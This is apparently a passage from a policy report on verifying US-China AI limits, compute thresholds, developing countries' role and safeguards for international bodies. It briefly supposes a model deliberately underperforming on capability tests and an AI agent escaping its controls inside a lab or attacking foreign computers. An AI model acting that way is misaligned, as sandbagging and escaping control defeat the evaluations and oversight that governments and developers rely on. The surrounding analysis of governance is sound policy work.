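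The method needs chips that save the fingerprints reliably and that their owner cannot tamper with, and computers that both American and Chinese officials trust. No two rival governments are known to have tried it on each other.

Protecting whistleblowers could help expose a large secret training run, because hundreds of people would know about it and any of them could report it. But whistleblowers are a poor substitute for inspectors. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly built a huge weapons programme after joining it. Western governments learned how large the programme was mainly after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, 17 years after the treaty.

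A treaty could require each state to let its engineers talk to inspectors in private and to protect them afterwards. An American engineer might well trust that promise, since a free press and courts would back it. An engineer on a Chinese state project would take a much greater risk by talking, so inspectors would probably learn more about American breaches than Chinese ones, and American negotiators would notice this imbalance.

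### What nuclear inspectors can see

The Finnish-Norwegian call proposes a global body that would "enable verification", and the usual model for this is the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare all their nuclear material. The agency's inspectors weigh and measure it, seal containers, install cameras and wipe surfaces for traces of undeclared work. In states that have accepted an additional protocol, inspectors can also visit undeclared places at short notice. They know what to look for, because the agency counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for a bomb.

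Nuclear inspections can detect false declarations. In 1992 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency analysed samples from North Korea and found that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. The agency asked to see two more sites, but North Korea refused, and in 2006 the country tested a nuclear bomb. Inspections gave other governments years of warning, but could not ensure that they responded effectively.

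Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, face looser inspections than other states because they choose which of their civilian sites to open. An AI agency on the same model could check data centres in Kenya or Norway while the United States and China decided what to show it. Either country could also veto a Security Council attempt to impose anything stricter.

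Software is also much harder to inspect than uranium. A thief can copy the weights of a trillion-parameter model onto a portable drive without the owner losing anything, which is impossible with uranium. Reactor fuel usually contains less than 5% uranium-235 and bomb material about 90%, so a measurement separates peaceful material from dangerous material fairly well, but the same AI model may help one person design a vaccine and another design a pathogen. An inspector who examines a model's weights and training code might also learn nearly everything a rival wants to know, whereas weighing uranium reveals little of commercial value.

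Most plans for verification start with computing power because AI chips, like uranium, are physical, expensive and hard to make. But the amount of uranium needed for a bomb stays about the same from year to year, while the computing power needed for a given AI ability keeps falling.

### How fast a limit on computing power would weaken

Suppose the United States and China agreed to ban training runs above 10^26 operations, the threshold that California's law on frontier developers also uses. An H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in practice, so a cluster of 100,000 would reach the limit in about 29 days and a cluster of 10,000 in about 289. On the day of signing, the ban would be reasonably easy to police, because anyone breaking it would need either a very conspicuous site or most of a year.

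Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations when the governments signed would take about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later, and proportionally less time.

| Years after signing | Operations for the same ability | Time with 100,000 chips | Time with 10,000 chips |
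|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29 days | 289 days |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5 days | 48 days |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 19 hours | 8 days |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 3 hours | 32 hours |

By the third year, 1,000 chips could do it in about two weeks, using roughly the power of 1,000 homes. To keep the same ability out of reach, the governments would have to cut the limit sixfold every year. After three years, the limit would be close to the amount of computation OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, and a great many universities and companies would need inspectors. The sixfold rate is an average from past models and could slow, but even a threefold rate would undermine the limit within a few years.

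The limit would also stop holding back developers who obeyed it. At the sixfold rate, a year after signing, a legal run of just under 10^26 operations would produce a model about as capable as one that needed nearly 6 × 10^26 on the day of signing. A government could therefore comply with the treaty while its companies built models much more capable than the treaty was meant to allow.

Computing power still matters, because researchers need chips to run the many experiments that lead to better algorithms. A limit on the number of chips each side owns or adds each year would restrict those experiments as well as the final training run, so it should stay effective longer than a limit on single runs. Inspectors could check it by counting chips, without examining training records. But it would also restrict the chips that hospitals, banks and advertisers use, and the United States would have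 to accept a ceiling on its largest advantage over China.

Another option is to limit what models can do. Governments could agree, for example, that any model able to break into a well-defended network needs special safeguards, however little computing went into it. Such a rule would target the danger directly and would not weaken as algorithms improved. But it would be hard to check, because inspectors can count chips without access to a model but need the owner's permission to test an unreleased one. The model might also deliberately perform worse during the test. A workable treaty would probably use chip counts to identify who could be training a dangerous model, and tests to check whether they had done so.

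### What could be checked now

A freeze on very large new data centres is the limit each side could most easily check today. Both have good satellites, and construction takes many months. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites in much the same way in 1972, when they agreed to limit missile launchers and not to interfere with each other's monitoring. A freeze would only slow growth, because it would not affect the thousands of existing sites.

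The American and Chinese governments can already test the models that each other's companies release. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, so an American institute can run them without asking permission. Chinese testers can use American models only through the companies' services, when they have access to those, but they can still learn a fair amount. Each government could therefore partly check a promise by the other not to release models that help people make biological weapons, though only after a model's release. Sharing the tests needs no verification, because a government that receives a useless test can ignore it. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested to EconoTimes that cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of this kind.

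A state can only partly check whether its rival is meeting a duty to report incidents. If an AI agent attacks computers in the other country, the victims may trace it and ask why they weren't warned. But if an agent escapes its controls and engineers catch it inside the laboratory, the other government will probably never know. Incidents that cross borders are the most likely to start a conflict, so a reporting channel that covered only those would still be worth having.

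Neither state could check today whether the other was obeying a ban on large training runs, because inspectors have no access to the data centres and no tested way to tell what computations the chips have run. Negotiators could settle access in a few months if both leaders wanted it. The technical tools would take longer, and the runs they must detect get smaller each year. A slowdown that depends on how a company uses a model internally, such as the legal wait Amodei proposes, would be even harder to check, because an inspector would have to know what thousands of engineers were doing with the model.

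The promise to keep humans involved in major military operations may be the hardest to check. A drone that needs an officer's approval can look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update could turn one into the other overnight. Even with full access, an inspector could not easily tell whether a commander weighs each strike or approves fifty in an hour because the machine suggested them. Both countries may still keep the promise, because their generals have their own reasons for not wanting a machine to start a war without them.

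## Whether international governance spreads power or concentrates it

If the United States and China agreed on limits on AI and checked each other's compliance, the other 191 members of the United Nations would have to live with limits that two governments had chosen. Supporters of shared governance say it would spread power by giving those countries a say. Critics answer that the strongest countries and companies would dominate the shared institutions too, or that the institutions would become a new centre of power.

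### Who takes part

In 2024 the UN advisory body found that 118 countries had joined none of the seven AI initiatives it examined, and that most of the others had joined very few.

| Initiatives joined | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 118 | 21 | 23 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 7 |

Only 14 of the 193 countries had joined five or more of the seven initiatives. In the Asia-Pacific group, 44 of 54 countries had joined none, compared with one of 23 in the Eastern European group. The advisory body's choice of initiatives partly explains that gap. The seven included the drafting of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, and nearly all Eastern European countries belong to the Council.

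The Chinese-led World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) made a newer count and found that only six of 40 countries had signed all five of the AI safety declarations it considered most important. The two counts use different lists, so comparing them can't show a trend, but in both a very small group takes part in everything listed.

Participation has since widened, mostly in agreements that impose few obligations. By late February 2026, 91 countries and organisations had joined the New Delhi summit's voluntary declaration, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). A much narrower group negotiated the Framework Convention, which creates legal duties. Of the 11 outside states that helped negotiate it, five were Latin American and none came from Africa, South Asia or Southeast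 Asia. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) adds that Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the treaty's committee only in 2025, after the negotiators had finished the text.

Counting signatures misses this difference, because a minister who endorses a finished document counts the same as one who helped to write it. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, argue that countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific should help to originate agreements, not merely sign them. The reasons are practical as well as moral. Oweke, in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?*, gives the example of cancer-detection software that misdiagnoses patients in poorer countries because its developers used data from rich ones. Such software might pass a safety test written only by rich countries.

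*Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) suggests that the strongest argument for including everyone may be effectiveness, since bad actors can move to wherever the rules don't apply. But that explains why every country should follow the rules, not why every country should help write them. Most countries follow the Financial Action Task Force's standards, for example, though few helped write them. The case for involving every country in writing the rules therefore rests more on fairness and on what governments know about harm in their own hospitals and banks.

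### What governments asked for in September 2026

At the General Assembly's meetings in September 2026, many governments outside the leading AI powers asked to help write the rules. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects their statements. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called a common legal framework "long overdue" and urged states to move faster towards a UN convention on AI. Mottley wanted rules "that every State has had the opportunity to shape". The Democratic Republic of Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" (Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance*, 2026).

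Congo and South Africa both linked AI to the minerals they mine, which suggests one way they might gain bargaining power. Congo produces most of the world's cobalt and has restricted exports since 2025. But manufacturers use cobalt mainly in batteries, so withholding it would hurt car makers much more than AI laboratories.

Other leaders asked mainly for access. Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, wanted technology transfer, training and affordable prices. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, proposed a global AI hub so that no country would miss out on the basic benefits. The American package for partner countries could meet much of this demand, but it could not satisfy countries that want a say in how AI is governed.

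Some governments wanted fewer rules. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, said the country refused "to surrender our technological future to paranoia". Argentina's president, Javier Milei, objected that state control of innovation gives some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create". He also promised limited liability for companies operating with AI agents, which could leave victims of an agent's mistakes with more of the loss. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own models and decide how to use them.

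These governments mostly agree that others should not make decisions for them, but they disagree about how much AI should be regulated. They could all help draft Türkiye's convention, though Argentina would presumably want it to contain very few rules.

### Limits that could lock in the leaders

Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, took seriously the calls to pace frontier AI development but warned that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He told the Security Council that a safety agenda could turn into technological exclusion if a few set the pace while restrictions held everyone else back. He argued that "a handful of companies or capitals" should not decide how to manage the risks of uncontrolled AI, because everyone would bear them (Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026)).

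The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers only the states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Pakistan never joined, and tested its own weapons in 1998. The five recognised powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament, but all five still have their arsenals. Even so, the treaty probably made the world safer. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or more countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. A limit on frontier AI could similarly protect Pakistanis while keeping Pakistan permanently behind the countries that already lead.

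The size of this effect depends on what the limit covers. A freeze on AI chips would preserve current shares, including the large American lead. A licensing requirement also favours large developers, though less obviously. If the tests and legal work cost $20 million, they add 2% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but triple the cost of a $10 million one.

A ceiling on what models can do would be better for latecomers, because they could still catch up to it. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a country that has a hundredth of the leader's computing power and can learn the same methods could reach a fixed ceiling about two and a half years after the leader. But the ceiling would protect the leader's advantage unless the leader stopped using anything it had already built above it, even internally. The legal wait that Amodei wants would also narrow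 the gap if it applied only to the most capable models.

A ceiling on abilities is much harder to check than a freeze on very large data centres. Governments that want a quick agreement will therefore be tempted to choose the freeze, which does more to keep the current leaders in place. That is a reason to pair a freeze with a promise of access for other countries, and perhaps an end date. Barbados, for example, is unlikely to train a frontier model even without a freeze, so the promise of access might matter much more to it than the right to build one.

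### Whose voices count inside the forums

Governments got most of the formal speaking time at the Global Dialogue in Geneva. The programme published by eTrade for all gave governments two hours in the opening plenary sessions and everyone else one hour. The UN says more than 1,000 organisations attended. They needed accreditation, and people could not attend in a purely personal capacity, according to CADE's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*.

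The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026), a group of civil society organisations, had asked in May for a quite different format, with at least half the time given to speakers from outside government and a chance for them and officials to answer each other directly. It also asked for travel money, a civil society representative to work with the co-chairs, and protection against reprisals. Speakers may need that protection if they criticise their own government's surveillance in Geneva and then have to return home.

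After the meeting, five civil society coalitions complained that there had been few chances to engage directly with governments and that women and Indigenous peoples were underrepresented. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), they also asked for help with visas. A campaigner from Lagos may miss the meeting for lack of a visa, a problem that a company with an office in Geneva does not have.

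Still, civil society groups sent the largest share of the written submissions, and more than half of all submissions came from Asia and Africa, according to *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026). Each themed discussion had one co-chair from a government and one from outside government. In *APC's keynote address at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, given on the second day, Chima (2026) urged governments to build on older internet forums where civil society already has a role.

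There is little public evidence that companies bought influence over the Dialogue. The UN lists four donors that supported participants from developing countries: the ASEAN Foundation, two German political foundations and Slovakia's foreign ministry. But speaking time and travel grants are a poor measure of company influence, because the largest companies have other ways to reach governments. Altman and Amodei addressed the Security Council in September, and their companies signed the Paris Declaration alongside governments in November. The declaration's weak promise on outside evaluation is better evidence of what companies can get than the Geneva timetable is.

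A more serious criticism from Aneja and Gupta is that the Dialogue and the Scientific Panel's report seldom identified the companies or governments responsible for harm. Taking submissions from many countries does not spread power if the final discussion does not mention who holds it.

### Shared rules and surveillance

Aneja and Gupta found that domestic surveillance was largely missing from the discussions in Geneva. Critics of authoritarian governments see this as what happens when those governments help set the agenda. In IPS's *AI Governance*, Samuel King of the civil society alliance CIVICUS argues that China promotes a state-led approach that shuts civil society out of governance entirely. King also criticises the European Union, whose AI Act allows some live facial recognition by police and lets immigration authorities use emotion recognition.

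The UN's cybercrime treaty suggests how multilateral rules could help governments watch their critics. Russia led the campaign for it, and in 2019 the General Assembly voted to begin work on it despite American and European opposition. The Assembly adopted the text in December 2024. Parties must help one another collect electronic evidence of serious crimes, defined as those with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Where insulting the ruler can bring five years in prison, a critic's private messages might count as such evidence.

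Democratic governments won safeguards during the negotiations. A party may refuse a request if it has good reason to think the aim is to punish someone for their political opinions, and Iran lost a vote to delete a clause protecting human rights. But refusal is optional, so a friendly government can still comply. Türkiye's proposed AI convention could have the same weakness, and would need firm prohibitions as well as grounds for refusal. The Third World Network reports that two coalitions at the Dialogue wanted a worldwide moratorium on the sale and use of spyware, remote biometric recognition and other systems that pose a high risk to human rights. An agreement that included this moratorium would at least restrict surveillance, although the governments most attached to surveillance would probably not join.

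### How to restrain an international body

People who fear a dangerous central authority are more likely to accept an international AI body if its founders limit its powers. Older institutions have tried several kinds of limits, with mixed results.

The simplest way to keep an international body from concentrating power is to give it a narrow mandate. The organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban runs about 300 stations around the world, which detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. It sends the data to member states, and they decide whether an explosion was nuclear and what to do about it. An AI body that only counted chips and recorded incidents would be similarly unlikely to concentrate power, but it might also have little effect, since North Korea kept testing despite being detected. The test-ban organisation cannot yet send inspectors to a suspected site, because the treaty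 will not enter into force until several more states, including the United States and China, ratify it.

An international body can keep the same officials from accusing, judging and punishing by giving those functions to separate offices. A prosecutor at the International Criminal Court, for example, needs the judges' permission to open an investigation on his or her own initiative. In November 2017 the prosecutor asked to investigate crimes in Afghanistan, including alleged torture by American forces. The judges refused in April 2019, and an appeal reversed their decision in March 2020. The check worked in that neither side could act alone, but the process took more than two years. An AI inspectorate would therefore need the power to order a short emergency stop on its own, with a separate panel ruling on anything longer.

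Brookings prefers a decentralised network of institutions to a single body. This would split the work further, avoid a central authority and let different groups try different methods. But a network tends to favour countries that already have laboratories, institutes and experts to contribute, and most of the 118 countries outside the seven initiatives have few of these.

Voting rules determine whether a body's largest members control it. At the International Monetary Fund, major changes need 85% of the votes, and the United States holds about 16%, so it alone can block them. The Montreal Protocol has a better rule for tightening its limits on chemicals. A two-thirds vote is enough if it includes majorities of both the developing countries and the other parties, and the decision binds every party without new ratification. In practice members have always reached consensus, perhaps partly because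 a lone objector knows it could lose a vote.

The ozone rule would suit a limit on training runs, because governments would have to tighten the limit often. Neither rich nor poor countries could impose a lower limit on the other group. But either group could block one, and a powerful state that expected to lose a vote might never join.

Judicial review protects people whom an international body treats unfairly. In October 2001 the Security Council put the Saudi businessman Yassin Kadi on a list of suspected supporters of terrorism, and governments froze his assets without a hearing. Seven years later the European Union's highest court struck down the EU's freeze as it applied to him, because nobody had shown him the evidence. The Council created an ombudsperson in 2009 to consider requests for removal from the list, and removed Kadi in 2012. If an AI agency used secret evidence to stop a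 researcher's work, the researcher would need a similar remedy, and should get it sooner than Kadi, who waited 11 years. Review can also weaken enforcement, because governments may withhold intelligence that a court could disclose.

An expiry date stops an institution from outliving its purpose, but it can also end one that is still needed. From 2009 a panel of experts monitored the Security Council's sanctions on North Korea, and the Council had to renew the panel's mandate every year. In March 2024 Russia, which was buying North Korean weapons, vetoed the renewal, and the panel closed. Eleven states then set up their own monitoring team outside the UN. An expiry date for an AI body would be safer if a majority vote could renew the mandate, so that no single government could end an investigation into itself.

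Open records make hidden influence easier to find. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change publishes the comments that experts and governments make on its drafts, with the authors' replies. In 2007, the panel wrongly reported that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. An outside review used the published comments and replies to show that reviewers had questioned the claim and the authors had not properly addressed their doubts.

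This openness takes a lot of work. One part of the climate panel's latest assessment drew more than 78,000 comments, and its writers had to answer them. The Global Dialogue publishes the written submissions it receives and names the donors who fund travel. Even so, the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports that people at a follow-up meeting wanted more transparency about how organisers turn submissions into an agenda. An inspectorate could publish much less than the panel or the Dialogue, because its files would contain companies' secrets and perhaps instructions for misusing a model.

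None of these safeguards helps a country that obeys the rules and gets nothing in return. Indonesia faced this problem in 2007, when it stopped sending samples of a dangerous flu virus to the World Health Organization because foreign companies might use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Four years later the organisation's members agreed on a system in which countries provide samples and manufacturers sign contracts to reserve part of their vaccine production for the organisation during a flu pandemic.

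An AI agreement could copy this by requiring frontier developers to reserve computing power or model access for countries that accept its limits. At the opening of the Dialogue, Guterres called for what Brookings described as "locked-in access for developing countries". Guaranteed access is the most direct answer to Pakistan's fear of gatekeeping, but it takes time to negotiate and lets more people use powerful models. This approach is also largely untested, because there has been no flu pandemic since the vaccine system began. The system did not cover Covid-19, and rich countries bought most of the early vaccines. Even if an AI developer signed a similar contract in good faith, its government could block the export, as Washington did with two Claude models in June 2026, so the government would have to sign too.
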